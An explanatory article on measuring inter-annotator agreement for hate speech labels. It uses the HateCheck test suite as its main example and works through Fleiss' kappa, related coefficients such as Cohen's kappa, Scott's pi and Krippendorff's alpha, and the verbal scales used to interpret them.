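# Inter-annotator agreement on hate speech labels: how to read Fleiss' kappa and what a high score proves

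## Agreement, gold labels and the HateCheck example

Inter-annotator agreement is the degree to which annotators who label the same material separately give it the same labels. Annotators are usually people, though some recent projects use a language model instead. Researchers use agreement to measure the quality of hate speech datasets, which are collections of texts, mostly social media posts, each with a label such as "hateful" or "non-hateful". Developers use these datasets to train detection software and to count its mistakes, so a wrong label harms both the software and the estimate of how well it works.

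Papers that report agreement usually give a single number, often Fleiss' kappa, which discounts the matches that chance alone would produce. It equals 1 when annotators always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance predicts. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) reported a kappa of 0.93 in *HateCheck* for 3,901 short texts that they wrote to test detection software. *HateCheck* is a good example because they published all the annotations and a detailed account of who the annotators were.

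### Several annotators, one gold label

Hate speech has no settled definition. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, sorts definitions into two families. Legal-style definitions follow anti-discrimination law and count abuse as hate speech only when it targets a protected group, or a person for belonging to one. Subjective definitions include anything that expresses hatred or seems to stem from it, so they depend much more on the reader's judgment. Saying "I hate you" to someone for reasons unrelated to race, religion or any other protected characteristic may be hate speech under a subjective definition, but not under a legal-style one. Legal-style definitions also vary because laws do. One US employment statute protects military veterans, while the United Arab Emirates does not treat sexual orientation as a protected characteristic.

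One person's label may reflect the text, that person's own idea of hate speech, or a lapse of attention. The label alone doesn't show which, so dataset builders collect several labels for each text. Thomas Davidson and colleagues (2017) hired crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, to label about 25,000 tweets. Most of the tweets (92%) received labels from three workers, and the rest from four to nine. Antigoni Maria Founta and colleagues (2018) had five crowd workers label each of roughly 100,000 tweets. The Gab Hate Corpus (2020) holds 27,665 posts from the social network Gab. According to *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021), it contains 86,529 labels from a pool of 18 annotators, with at least three annotators for each post.

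Most uses of a dataset need a single label per text, called the gold label, which the dataset treats as right. The standard way to choose it is a majority vote, which hides how much the annotators disagreed. *Building Arabic NLP from the Ground Up* (2026) gives the example of a statement that 40% of Arabic speakers consider offensive and 60% do not. Its gold label is "not hate speech", the same label that a statement nobody finds offensive would get.

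The other way is for the authors, or experts they trust, to decide the gold label themselves and then have annotators check it. In HateCheck, the authors decided the labels. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, note that researchers often use "gold" only for such expert labels and call a majority label "silver". Hate speech researchers use "gold" for both, so a reader has to find out in each case where the label came from.

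### How agreement came to stand in for correctness

There is no independent list of right answers to check a gold label against, however the label was produced. Harvey and colleagues point out that if such a list covered every text, nobody would need annotators. Any project with at least two labels per text can calculate agreement without a list, which explains much of the measure's popularity.

*Assessing agreement on classification tasks* (Carletta, 1996) describes how linguists who studied dialogue once printed a few examples with their own interpretation and left readers to decide whether it was plausible. By 1996, researchers had begun to ask for evidence that other people could make the same judgements, because without it nobody could expect to replicate the results. Carletta proposed that they adopt kappa from content analysis, the branch of social science that sorts newspaper articles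 and other texts into categories, and the field did so.

Carletta argued that in subjective labelling "there are no real experts", and what counts is how well newcomers manage with written instructions alone. She did not see kappa as a test against the truth. Comparing a newcomer's labels with an expert's can still be useful, but in her view it shows how well the instructions convey what the expert thinks they convey, not how accurate the newcomer is.

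Researchers have since come to use the score as evidence that their labels are valid. In November and December 2025, Harvey and colleagues interviewed ten researchers who had worked on annotation projects in law, education and machine learning. Most of those who managed projects calculated agreement and tried to raise it. Several said that high agreement does not imply correct labels, but they felt they needed a high score before outsiders would accept their labels. One described "a gap between what is publishable" and what researchers ought to be doing. Ten North American researchers cannot represent the whole field, but Harvey and colleagues found the same habit in the published literature.

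Pursuing agreement can mean losing useful information, as one of the interviews shows. A researcher was labelling trial transcripts for gender stereotypes, such as insinuations about a woman's sexual behaviour. Speakers in court constantly interrupt each other, and her team could not settle whether to count a broken-up exchange once or three times. They decided to label longer stretches of text because that would raise agreement, but they could then no longer count how often an insinuation came up. She thought the repetition mattered, since a listener is likely to take more from a claim heard five times than from one heard once.

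### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how consistently a labelling procedure gives the same result, and validity is whether the labels capture what they are supposed to capture. *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics* (Artstein and Poesio, 2008), a survey of agreement measures, treats reliability as a precondition of validity. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the labelling scheme does not suit the material. Artstein and Poesio compare inconsistent annotators to witnesses who contradict each other, which makes it hard for others to know what happened.

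Agreement between annotators does not prove that their labels are correct. Two observers, they write, "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong". When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. When they agree, either both are right or both are wrong, and their agreement does not show which.

Artstein's lecture slides, *Agreement as a window to the process of corpus annotation* (2012), illustrate the difference with two thermometers. Repeated readings vary by 0.1°C either way on a mercury thermometer and by 0.4°C on an infrared one, so the mercury thermometer is more reliable. Artstein then asks what happens if it has not been properly calibrated. Suppose its scale is two degrees too high. A patient at 37.0°C will get readings between 38.9°C and 39.1°C, which agree closely but all show a fever the patient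 does not have. The infrared thermometer, if its scale is right, will give readings between 36.6°C and 37.4°C, which vary more but are all closer to the true temperature. Taking more readings with the mercury thermometer will not expose the fault, so someone has to compare it with something else.

In annotation, the instrument is a group of people together with their instructions. Artstein argues that when these people independently label a text the same way, they have absorbed the same instructions and will apply them consistently to new material of the same kind. He claims only that the labels "may be correct", and adds that results from one kind of text do not carry over to another.

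Artstein also gives an example from medicine. In a 2012 study by Scott, Barone and Koeling, annotators judged how likely a diagnosis was from cautious phrases in medical notes, such as "possible early pneumonia". Those with medical training took the phrases to mean a greater likelihood than those without it did. Artstein observes that each group has its own degree of reliability, but that one is probably more correct than the other. A researcher who recruited only untrained annotators could have measured good agreement and seen no sign of a problem.

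In more recent work on measurement, Harvey and colleagues describe annotation as a sequence in which researchers define a concept, turn the definition into a procedure, apply the procedure to each item, and examine the results. Agreement between annotators mainly shows whether they applied the procedure alike. It can be high even when the definition is poor or everyone misreads the instructions in the same way. James (2026) likewise warns in *Counting on Consensus* that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may come from ambiguous texts. He advises authors to publish evidence of validity next to the agreement score, such as examples of ambiguous cases or a comparison with an outside reference.

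### How HateCheck's authors built it

HateCheck uses a method from software engineering, where testers give a program chosen inputs and check that it returns the required outputs. Röttger and colleagues divided hate speech detection into 29 functional tests. Eighteen cover different ways of expressing hate, such as threats, slurs and dehumanising descriptions. The other 11 cover non-hateful texts that resemble hate speech on the surface. Each text, or test case, has a gold label of hateful or non-hateful.

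HateCheck defines hate speech as abuse "targeted at a protected group" or at its members for being part of that group. Its protected characteristics are age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation, a list based on laws such as the UK's Equality Act of 2010 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. This legal-style definition settles some cases that might otherwise cause argument. For example, HateCheck treats violent abuse of artists or capitalists as non-hateful because profession and economic class are not on the list.

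The table gives a few of the cases. [GROUP] replaces the name of a protected group, and [SLUR] replaces a slur.

| What the test covers | Example | Gold label |
|---|---|---|
| Strong negative emotion about a group | "I hate [GROUP]." | hateful |
| Positive statement about a group | "I love [GROUP]." | non-hateful |
| Implicit derogation | "[GROUP] belong in a zoo." | hateful |
| Hate that uses a slur | "You are just a [SLUR] to me." | hateful |
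| Negated hateful statement | "No [GROUP] deserves to die." | non-hateful |
| Criticism that quotes hate speech | "Statements like '[GROUP] are scum' are deeply hurtful." | non-hateful |
| Abuse of a group without protected status | "Artists are parasites to our society." | non-hateful |

A test suite needs labels that nobody would seriously contest, because testers will count every departure from them as the software's error. HateCheck started with 59 candidate tests, drawn from earlier research and from interviews with 21 employees of 16 British, German and American non-governmental organisations that deal with online hate. It excluded anything that depended on images, other languages or the surrounding conversation. To keep its labels uncontested, it also excluded topics on which the interviewees and the literature lacked broad consensus, including humour. Researchers regard hateful jokes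 as an important problem for detection, but whether a joke is hateful depends heavily on the values of the person judging it. One interviewee said, "it's a value judgment thing".

The lead author wrote most of the cases between 23 November and 13 December 2020, and two co-authors reviewed them all. Of the 3,901 cases, 3,495 came from 460 templates. A template is a sentence with a gap, which the authors filled with each group name or slur in turn. HateCheck covers seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. "I hate [GROUP]" therefore yields seven cases that differ by a word or two. The authors wrote the remaining 406 cases one at a time, so they composed 866 separate sentences in all. The same figure appears in the *Dataset Card for HateCheck* on Hugging Face, the website that distributes the data. The cases average about nine words.

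Of the 3,901 cases, 2,659 (68.2%) are hateful and 1,242 are non-hateful. The hateful share is much lower in collections of real posts, such as the Davidson tweets (5.8%) and the Founta tweets (5.0%).

HateCheck's authors set the gold labels when they designed the functional tests, rather than taking them from annotators' votes. Every case within a test has the same label. For example, every case in the test for negated hate, including "No [GROUP] deserves to die", was labelled non-hateful before annotators saw it.

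### The validation and the people who did it

To check these labels, Röttger and colleagues recruited ten annotators for two weeks of paid work. In the first week they introduced the task, had the annotators label 100 practice cases, and gave each annotator individual feedback. Röttger later described this as training for prescriptive annotation, in which annotators apply the researchers' definition whatever their own view of a text. In the second week each annotator labelled about 2,000 cases independently, and every case received exactly five labels from a varying set of annotators. Annotators could also flag cases as unrealistic. They flagged 23 cases, none more than once.

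Fleiss' kappa for the HateCheck labels was 0.93, which counts as "almost perfect" on a widely used scale. Agreement on hate speech labels is usually much lower. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) reports agreement of 0.46 for HateXplain, a hate speech dataset from 2021. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites a Fleiss' kappa of 0.19 from an earlier study and notes that many hate speech studies report no agreement score.

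HateCheck also compares the annotators' labels with the gold labels its authors had assigned. At least four of the five annotators chose the gold label for 3,879 of the 3,901 cases (99.4%). In Founta and colleagues' study, which also used five annotators per text, four of the five agreed on a label for only 55.9% of tweets. The comparison somewhat favours HateCheck, because Founta's crowd workers had to choose among four labels (hateful, abusive, spam and normal) and read real tweets.

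Kappa depends only on how the annotators' labels compare with one another, while the 99.4% depends on how they compare with the gold labels. If the authors had reversed every gold label after annotation, kappa would still be 0.93, but the 99.4% would have collapsed. On Carletta's view of experts, even the 99.4% shows only how well a week of training conveyed the authors' understanding of hate speech, not whether that understanding is right.

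In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators matched the gold label. The authors removed these and every other case from the same templates, so that the suite would not have fewer cases about some groups than about others. They removed 173 cases in total, 151 of which had met the four-out-of-five standard. The released version of HateCheck has 3,728 cases.

HateCheck also includes a profile of its ten annotators. Seven were women and three were men. Six were between 18 and 29 years old and four were in their thirties. Seven had a postgraduate degree. Six were British, and the others were Polish, Spanish, Argentinian and Irish. Seven were native speakers of English and the others were fluent. Seven identified as White, two as Middle Eastern and one as having a mixed ethnic background. All ten had worked on at least one hate speech dataset before, and eight had been targets of online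 abuse. The profile does not give the annotators' religion, disability status or sexual orientation, although the test cases concern Muslims, disabled people and gay people.

HateCheck includes a test for reclaimed slurs, which members of some groups use about themselves in a friendly or defiant way. The gold label for these cases is non-hateful. Before the annotation began, the authors asked people in their personal networks who belonged to the groups concerned whether the cases were valid and realistic examples of reclaimed use. These people accepted every case. The check was informal, and the authors do not report how many people they asked. However, it added the judgement of people who might use the words that way themselves, which the five labels per case could not guarantee. The other 28 tests had no such check.

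Röttger and colleagues describe HateCheck's gold labels as "validated by near-perfect agreement between annotators". "Validated" could mean several things here. A kappa of 0.93 might support the conclusion that these ten people read these sentences alike, or that another team with the same training would label them the same way. A reader might go further and conclude that the labels are correct under the paper's definition, or that they would satisfy the people the sentences are about. Which of these conclusions does the kappa support?

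## How Fleiss' kappa is calculated

Fleiss' kappa uses only the number of annotators who chose each label for each text. The American biostatistician Joseph Fleiss introduced it in 1971, and it is simple enough to calculate by hand for a small collection of texts.

### Ten comments and five annotators

Suppose five annotators each label the same ten comments as hateful or non-hateful. The five annotators form ten pairs, and a pair agrees on a comment when both members give it the same label. If h annotators choose the same label for a comment, they form h × (h − 1) / 2 agreeing pairs.

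| Comment | "Hateful" labels | "Non-hateful" labels | Agreeing pairs out of 10 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 5 | 0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 7 | 1 | 4 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 8 to 10 (each) | 0 | 5 | 10 | 1.0 |

On comment 6, the three annotators who chose "hateful" form three agreeing pairs and the two who chose "non-hateful" form one, so four of the ten pairs agree. On comments 5 and 7, one annotator disagrees with each of the other four, so four of the ten pairs disagree. Agreement on those comments is therefore 60%, even though 80% of the annotators chose the same label.

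Observed agreement is the mean of the ten scores, which is 8.6 / 10 = 0.86.

Chance agreement depends on how often the annotators used each label overall. Of the 50 labels they gave, 28 were "hateful" (a share of 0.56) and 22 were "non-hateful" (0.44). Two labels drawn at random in these proportions would both be "hateful" with probability 0.56 × 0.56 = 0.314 and both "non-hateful" with probability 0.44 × 0.44 = 0.194, so they would match with probability 0.507. With more than two possible labels, chance agreement is still the sum of the squared shares.

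Kappa then compares the two figures:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.507) / (1 − 0.507) = 0.72

The denominator is the most agreement above chance that annotators could reach, and the numerator is how much these five did reach. They achieved 72% of the possible agreement above chance. This doesn't mean that 72% of their labels were right, or that they guessed on the rest. Chance agreement is only a benchmark, the agreement to expect if the labels had nothing to do with the texts.

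Kappa also equals one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to chance disagreement. The annotators disagreed on 14% of pairs, and 49.3% would be expected by chance, so kappa is again 1 − 0.14/0.493 ≈ 0.72.

### One dispute in ten

Suppose the annotators discuss comment 6, on which they split three to two, and the two who chose "non-hateful" change their labels. Observed agreement rises to 0.92. The share of "hateful" labels rises to 0.60, which moves chance agreement to 0.52, and kappa becomes 0.40 / 0.48 = 0.83. On the verbal scale that most papers use, the result goes from "substantial" to "almost perfect" because two people changed one label each. If the other three had changed their labels instead, kappa would have been 0.84, so the score rises by almost the same amount whichever side is right.

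A single comment affects kappa this much only because there are ten. In a collection the size of HateCheck, with 3,901 texts, making one three-to-two split unanimous would raise kappa by less than 0.001. Smaller studies should report a confidence interval as well as a score. Fleiss illustrated his method with 30 psychiatric patients, each diagnosed by six raters. *Measures of Agreement with Multiple Raters* (2024) gives a kappa of 0.43 for his data, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.31 to 0.54.

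Counting agreement by pairs is also a choice. The same paper recalculates Fleiss' data with a stricter measure that credits only unanimous groups, and the score falls to 0.33 for groups of three raters and 0.17 for all six. On the ten comments, a chance-corrected score for unanimity among all five annotators would be about 0.68. Reading 0.72 as a measure of how often everybody agreed is therefore too optimistic.

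### The gold label is not in the formula

The calculation doesn't use the correct labels for the ten comments. If every annotator had given the opposite label to every comment, the numbers choosing "hateful" would be 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 and 5. Each comment would have the same number of agreeing pairs as before, and the shares of the two labels would swap, leaving the sum of their squares at 0.507. Kappa would therefore still be 0.72.

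The result is nearly the same if the annotators reverse only one unanimous label. If all five call comment 1 non-hateful instead of hateful, observed agreement stays at 0.86, chance agreement falls from 0.507 to 0.503, and kappa rises from 0.716 to 0.718. If comment 1 really is hateful, this unanimous mistake slightly raises kappa.

Fleiss' kappa can reflect a wrong label only when at least one annotator disagrees with it, and then the calculation does not distinguish the wrong label from the right one.

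### The highest and lowest scores

Kappa is 1 when every pair of annotators agrees on every text, as long as they used at least two labels across the collection. If all five annotators called all ten comments hateful, observed and chance agreement would both be 1. The formula would then divide zero by zero, leaving kappa undefined even if the labels were sensible.

*Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) puts the lowest possible value of Fleiss' kappa at −1 / (n − 1), where n is the number of annotators per text. For five annotators, the limit is −0.25. Large groups cannot disagree as completely as two people can, because when five people choose between two labels, some of them must match. Guides often give the lowest value as −1, as *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data* (2016) does, but this is correct only for two annotators.

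A group can reach the limit even if it has more annotators than there are categories, although Moons and Vandervieren say it cannot. If three of the five annotators call every comment hateful and the other two call every comment non-hateful, observed agreement is 0.4, chance agreement is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, and kappa is −0.12 / 0.48 = −0.25. A four-to-one split on every comment also gives −0.25, even though 60% of pairs agree. In both cases every comment gets the same set of labels, so the labels give no information about how the comments differ.

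### Working back from HateCheck's 0.93

Working backwards from HateCheck's score shows roughly how much its annotators disagreed. Röttger and colleagues do not report these numbers, so the calculation below estimates them from published figures. Readers can get an exact count from the released annotations.

Of the 3,901 cases, 68.2% have the gold label "hateful". The annotators almost always chose the gold label, so their own share of "hateful" labels must be close to 68.2%. Chance agreement is then 0.682² + 0.318² = 0.566, and the disagreement expected by chance is 0.434. A kappa of 0.93 means that actual disagreement was 7% of this, or about 0.03, so observed agreement was about 0.97.

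A mean disagreement of 0.03 across 3,901 cases adds up to about 118. Each case with a lone dissenter contributes 0.4, and each three-to-two split contributes 0.6. If every disagreement involved a lone dissenter, annotators would have disagreed on about 296 cases.

In 22 cases, fewer than four of the five annotators chose the gold label, but the paper does not give the exact split. If all 22 were three-to-two splits, they would account for 13 of the 118, leaving about 263 cases with a lone dissenter. The published kappa is rounded, so the true value could be between 0.925 and 0.935. Allowing for both uncertainties, one annotator disagreed with the other four on roughly 240 to 320 cases, or 6% to 8% of the suite. The annotators' actual share of "hateful" labels could differ a little from 68.2%, but this would move either end of the range by only about ten cases.

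HateCheck also reports that at least four of five annotators chose the gold label in 99.4% of cases, but this figure counts a case with one dissenter as a success. By the estimate above, all five annotators gave the same label in about 92% or 93% of cases, which is still very high and amounts to one dissenting label in every 60 to 80. Kappa doesn't show who dissented. If the ten annotators had dissented equally often, each would have been the only dissenter about 24 to 32 times in roughly 2,000 cases. Kappa could have been the same if one person with a different idea of hate speech had been responsible for most of the dissents.

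### Annotators who take turns

Five annotators labelled each HateCheck case, but not always the same five. Many hate speech projects rotate annotators this way, because few people can or should read thousands of abusive texts.

In *Measuring nominal scale agreement among many raters*, Fleiss extended earlier work on a fixed pair of raters to cases where every subject has the same number of raters, but not necessarily the same people. The raters can differ between subjects because the calculation doesn't need their identities. It starts from a table that, as Artstein and Poesio note, doesn't record who gave which label.

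Fleiss' kappa assumes that the annotators are interchangeable. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (2025), the raters should be a random selection from a larger population. *HateCheck* drew the five annotators for each case at random from a pool of ten, but it recruited those ten itself, and all of them had worked on hate speech data before. The score describes agreement between any two members of that pool. Whether it applies to other people depends on how typical the pool was, which the formula doesn't measure.

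### Scott, Cohen and Randolph

Fleiss named his coefficient kappa after Jacob Cohen's 1960 measure for two raters. Artstein and Poesio call this an unfortunate choice, because Fleiss' formula extends an older measure, Scott's pi (1955). With two annotators per text, Fleiss' kappa and Scott's pi are identical. Many studies that claim to extend Cohen's kappa to larger groups report Fleiss' coefficient, so when a paper mentions only "kappa", it can be unclear which coefficient was calculated.

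These coefficients share one formula and the same observed agreement, but they estimate chance agreement differently. Artstein and Poesio demonstrate the effect on a small example. Two annotators sort 100 utterances from conversations into statements and requests for information. The annotators agree on 70 utterances, 20 statements and 50 requests. One labels 30 utterances as statements and the other labels 40.

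| Coefficient | Label shares expected by chance | Chance agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S (1954) | equal for every category | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Scott's pi | both annotators' labels pooled | 0.545 | 0.341 |
| Cohen's kappa | each annotator's own shares | 0.54 | 0.348 |

Randolph's kappa extends S to groups of any size. Chance agreement is always one divided by the number of categories, so it is 0.5 for a choice between hateful and non-hateful. On the ten comments, Randolph's kappa is (0.86 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.72, the same as Fleiss' kappa to two decimals, because the annotators used the two labels about equally often. The two scores differ more as one label becomes more common than the other.

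As Scott pointed out in 1955, fixing chance in this way lets researchers raise the score by adding categories that nobody uses. If the instructions for the ten comments had included a third option, "unclear", that no annotator chose, Randolph's kappa would have risen from 0.72 to 0.79 with the same labels. Fleiss' kappa would not have changed, since an unused category has a share of zero.

The choice between Scott's approach and Cohen's has caused a longer argument. *Beyond kappa* (Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues, 1999) notes that the two measures are equivalent when both raters use the categories in the same proportions. They differ when one rater applies a label more often than the other, as can easily happen with hate speech. Suppose one annotator calls 70 of 100 comments hateful, and another calls only 30 of those 70 hateful and none of the rest. They agree on 60 comments, and all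 40 disagreements go the same way. Cohen's kappa is 0.31, while Scott's pi is 0.20. If two annotators also agree on 60 comments but each call 50 hateful, their disagreements go both ways equally and both coefficients are 0.20.

Cohen's kappa is therefore higher for the pair with a consistent difference in standards. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, regard this as a serious fault, because systematic disagreement is evidence that the data are unreliable. Artstein and Poesio think the two coefficients measure different things. Cohen's kappa measures how far these two annotators exceeded the agreement that their own habits would produce, and Scott's pi measures the same for any two annotators. Scott's pi seems more useful if other people will use the labels or if the annotators rotate.

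You can't tell from either coefficient which annotator applies the label more freely. *Another Look at Inter-Rater Agreement* (1986) recommends testing whether the raters use the categories in the same proportions before calculating anything else. For a hate speech dataset, publishing the share of texts that each annotator called hateful would help.

### Krippendorff's alpha

Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of labels for every text. The tweets in Davidson and colleagues' 2017 dataset have three to nine labels each, so a researcher would have to drop some tweets or discard extra labels to calculate the standard kappa.

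Krippendorff's alpha avoids this. It uses the disagreement form of the calculation, one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, and it estimates chance from the pooled labels, as Fleiss' kappa does. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers and 12 items, where 7 of the 48 possible labels are missing. One item has only one label, which he ignores because it cannot form a pair. Alpha, calculated from the other 40 labels, is 0.743.

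Alpha can also give less weight to smaller disagreements when categories are ordered, as they are in many annotation schemes (for example, "inoffensive", "offensive" and "hateful"). Fleiss' kappa treats a disagreement between neighbouring categories the same as one between the extremes. When Krippendorff treats the five categories in his example as ranks, alpha rises from 0.743 to 0.815.

Taking the order of the categories into account can have a much larger effect. Hayes and Krippendorff describe five observers who rated how 40 newspaper articles portrayed a political challenger, on a four-point scale from sure loser to likely winner. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.76 when it accounted for the order and 0.48 when it didn't, because most disagreements were only one step apart. Comparing an ordinal alpha from one dataset with a Fleiss' kappa from another can therefore make the first set of annotators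 look far more consistent than they were.

When the categories have no order and no labels are missing, alpha and Fleiss' kappa differ only by a correction for small samples. For the ten comments, which have 50 labels in total, alpha is 0.722 and Fleiss' kappa is 0.716. HateCheck has 19,505 labels, so the difference is negligible.

The choice of coefficient generally makes little difference for HateCheck, which has five labels per case and only two categories. Alpha would be 0.93, and Randolph's kappa would be about 0.94 using the estimate of observed agreement above. Calculating a version of Cohen's kappa would require each annotator's individual labels, but Artstein and Poesio point out that when agreement is high, annotators must be using the categories in similar proportions, which keeps Cohen's result close to Scott's.

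## What "substantial" and "almost perfect" are worth

The scale that turns a kappa of 0.93 into "almost perfect" agreement comes from an article on statistical method in the journal *Biometrics*. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, set out a general way to test how far observers agree, and they wanted consistent words for the kappas in their worked example. They chose these:

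| Kappa | Strength of agreement |
|---|---|
| below 0.00 | poor |
| 0.00 to 0.20 | slight |
| 0.21 to 0.40 | fair |
| 0.41 to 0.60 | moderate |
| 0.61 to 0.80 | substantial |
| 0.81 to 1.00 | almost perfect |

### Two neurologists and four diagnoses

The example uses data from a 1953 study of multiple sclerosis. A neurologist in Winnipeg and another in New Orleans each reviewed the records of 149 patients from Winnipeg and 69 from New Orleans. They sorted every patient into one of four classes: certain multiple sclerosis, probable, possible (odds of 50:50), and a last class for doubtful, unlikely or definitely not. They chose the same class for 43% of the Winnipeg patients and 48% of the New Orleans patients, with kappas of 0.208 and 0.297. Strictly speaking, 0.208 has no label, because "slight" ends at 0.20 and "fair" begins at 0.21.

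Landis and Koch then relaxed the definition of agreement in steps, counting more neighbouring diagnoses as a match each time. In the most relaxed version, only diagnoses at least two classes apart counted as disagreement, and kappa rose to 0.596 for Winnipeg and 0.789 for New Orleans. None of their kappas reached the "almost perfect" range.

Landis and Koch called the divisions between these labels "clearly arbitrary" and offered them, without arguing for them, as benchmarks for discussing their multiple sclerosis example. Some encyclopedia entries say the scale was made for two annotators and two classes, which would resemble a choice between hateful and non-hateful, but the example had two observers and four classes.

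### How the words drifted

Later authors often treat the scale as an established standard. *LAMUS* (2026), which presents a collection of sentences from US court decisions labelled by a language model, calls it "the standard interpretation scale". Human annotators who checked the model's labels reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.85. The paper describes this as "almost perfect" and concludes that it validates both the annotation guidelines and the model's reliability. Landis and Koch's article does not support that conclusion, because they claimed only to name ranges of agreement between observers.

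Other papers misstate the scale. *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection in Social Media Using Translation-Based Approaches* (2025) reports a Fleiss' kappa of 0.821 for 10,193 tweets and calls it "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale, where it would be "almost perfect". The paper's table starts "substantial" at 0.80 and "moderate" at 0.60, which makes the result sound more modest. *Citation Recommendation based on Argumentative Zoning of User Queries* (2025), from outside hate speech research, attributes to earlier research the rule that any kappa over 0.6 is "almost perfect", then calls its own 0.68 "substantial", contrary to that rule. A kappa of 0.68 is therefore "moderate" in the first paper's table, "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale and "almost perfect" under the rule in the second paper.

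### Rival scales

Even when authors copy a scale correctly, they have several to choose from. AgreeStat's *Benchmarking Inter-Rater Reliability Coefficients*, a handbook chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, compares three. Fleiss proposed one in 1981 with only three levels: poor below 0.40, intermediate to good from 0.40 to 0.75, and excellent above that. In 1991, the medical statistician Douglas Altman kept most of Landis and Koch's boundaries but renamed the levels, calling the top two "good" and "very good".

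In *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa*, a section of his 2015 statistics textbook, Bland prefers Altman's wording because "almost perfect" seems to him "too good to be true". He also says that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessments, which no general scale can reflect.

Content analysis has a stricter tradition. In 1980 Krippendorff suggested treating values above 0.8 as reliable and drawing only tentative conclusions from values between 0.667 and 0.8. Carletta passed these thresholds on to language researchers in 1996, and many have aimed for 0.8 ever since. Artstein and Poesio point out that Krippendorff had been cautious about the lower threshold, and that by 2004 he considered 0.8 the minimum for any serious purpose and called even that "a pretty low standard". In a 2002 textbook, Kimberly Neuendorf reviewed several proposals and concluded that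 everyone would accept 0.90, most people would accept 0.80 in most situations, and people disagreed greatly about anything lower.

The table applies four of the scales to four scores. The ten comments in the previous section have a kappa of 0.72, and HateCheck has 0.93. The other two scores are typical of the lower ones that hate speech projects report.

| Scale | 0.45 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
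| Landis and Koch (1977) | moderate | substantial | substantial | almost perfect |
| Fleiss (1981) | intermediate to good | intermediate to good | intermediate to good | excellent |
| Altman (1991) | moderate | good | good | very good |
| Krippendorff (1980) | too low | too low | tentative conclusions only | reliable |

The scales agree that 0.93 is high, so HateCheck's description of its agreement doesn't depend on which one is used. They conflict in the middle range, where many hate speech datasets fall. A team with a kappa of 0.63 can correctly report "substantial agreement" and cite Landis and Koch, while a content analyst following Krippendorff would draw no conclusions from the same labels.

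James notes that researchers have never universally accepted the thresholds, and he cites two recent attempts to improve on them. Wong and colleagues (2021) argued that fixed cut-offs are too rigid for subjective tasks and proposed judging a score against a replication of the same annotation. Klie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 591 language datasets and found many that reported a kappa without considering label imbalance, the number of texts labelled, or the annotators' expertise.

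### Thresholds and machine learning

A kappa above 0.8 does not guarantee that labelled data is fit for training a model. Carletta herself tested the threshold in simulations with Dennis Reidsma in 2008. According to Artstein and Poesio, the simulations showed that agreement coefficients were poor predictors of whether a model could learn from the data. Models could learn well from unreliable labels if the disagreements followed no pattern, but could go wrong even on highly reliable labels if the disagreements were systematic.

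If hate speech annotators occasionally press the wrong button, their errors are random, and a model with enough examples can still learn the underlying rule. But if one annotator marks every post containing [SLUR] as hateful, including friendly uses, the model can learn that habit as part of the definition. Kappa may stay high because such posts are a small part of the collection.

Artstein and Poesio accepted the finding but thought it answered a different question. In their view, researchers measure reliability to find out whether the labels capture something real, and a model can learn a meaningless pattern. They regard acceptable agreement as a minimum requirement for meaningful labels, and think that deciding whether the guidelines make sense takes judgement. Their reply applies especially to a test suite like HateCheck, which developers use to test models rather than to train them.

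They were less sure about the threshold, and called deciding what level of agreement is adequate "little more than a black art". Only values above 0.8 had ensured reasonable quality in their own annotation projects, so they suggested 0.8 if there had to be a threshold. But they did not want a fixed score to be a condition of publication, and other researchers had built useful collections with agreement of about 0.7. They asked authors to publish a table showing which labels annotators confused with which, and to report how many annotators there were, whether they worked independently, and whether they relied only on the written instructions.

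### Beating chance is easy

Some papers report that their kappa is "statistically significant", usually with a very small p-value. The test checks whether annotators could have produced the score by labelling without regard to the texts, which hardly anyone suspects them of doing. When Cohen introduced his kappa in 1960, he wrote that knowing only that a score is beyond chance "is trivial", because people expect much more from a measurement.

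Bland gives an example of a low kappa that easily passes the test. Ten practitioners of transactional analysis, a school of psychotherapy, watched recordings of discussions between people with anorexia and their families. They classified 40 statements by whether the speaker was taking the role of adult, parent or child. Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, which is below every threshold in content analysis but nearly 20 standard errors above zero, so the analysts were not just guessing, even though they often disagreed.

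The test is even easier to pass with more texts. For five annotators and two labels, the standard error under pure guessing is the square root of 2 / (20 × the number of texts). With HateCheck's 3,901 cases, that is 0.005, so a kappa of 0.01 would be significant at the 5% level.

A confidence interval is more useful because it gives the range of values compatible with the data. In another of Bland's examples, 94 Derbyshire schoolchildren were asked whether they had ever smoked a cigarette, once on a questionnaire and once in an interview. 86 gave the same answer both times, and kappa was 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.93. The lower end is about where Krippendorff begins to allow tentative conclusions, and the upper end is HateCheck's score. With four times as many children and the same pattern of answers, the interval would be half as wide, from about 0.73 to 0.87.

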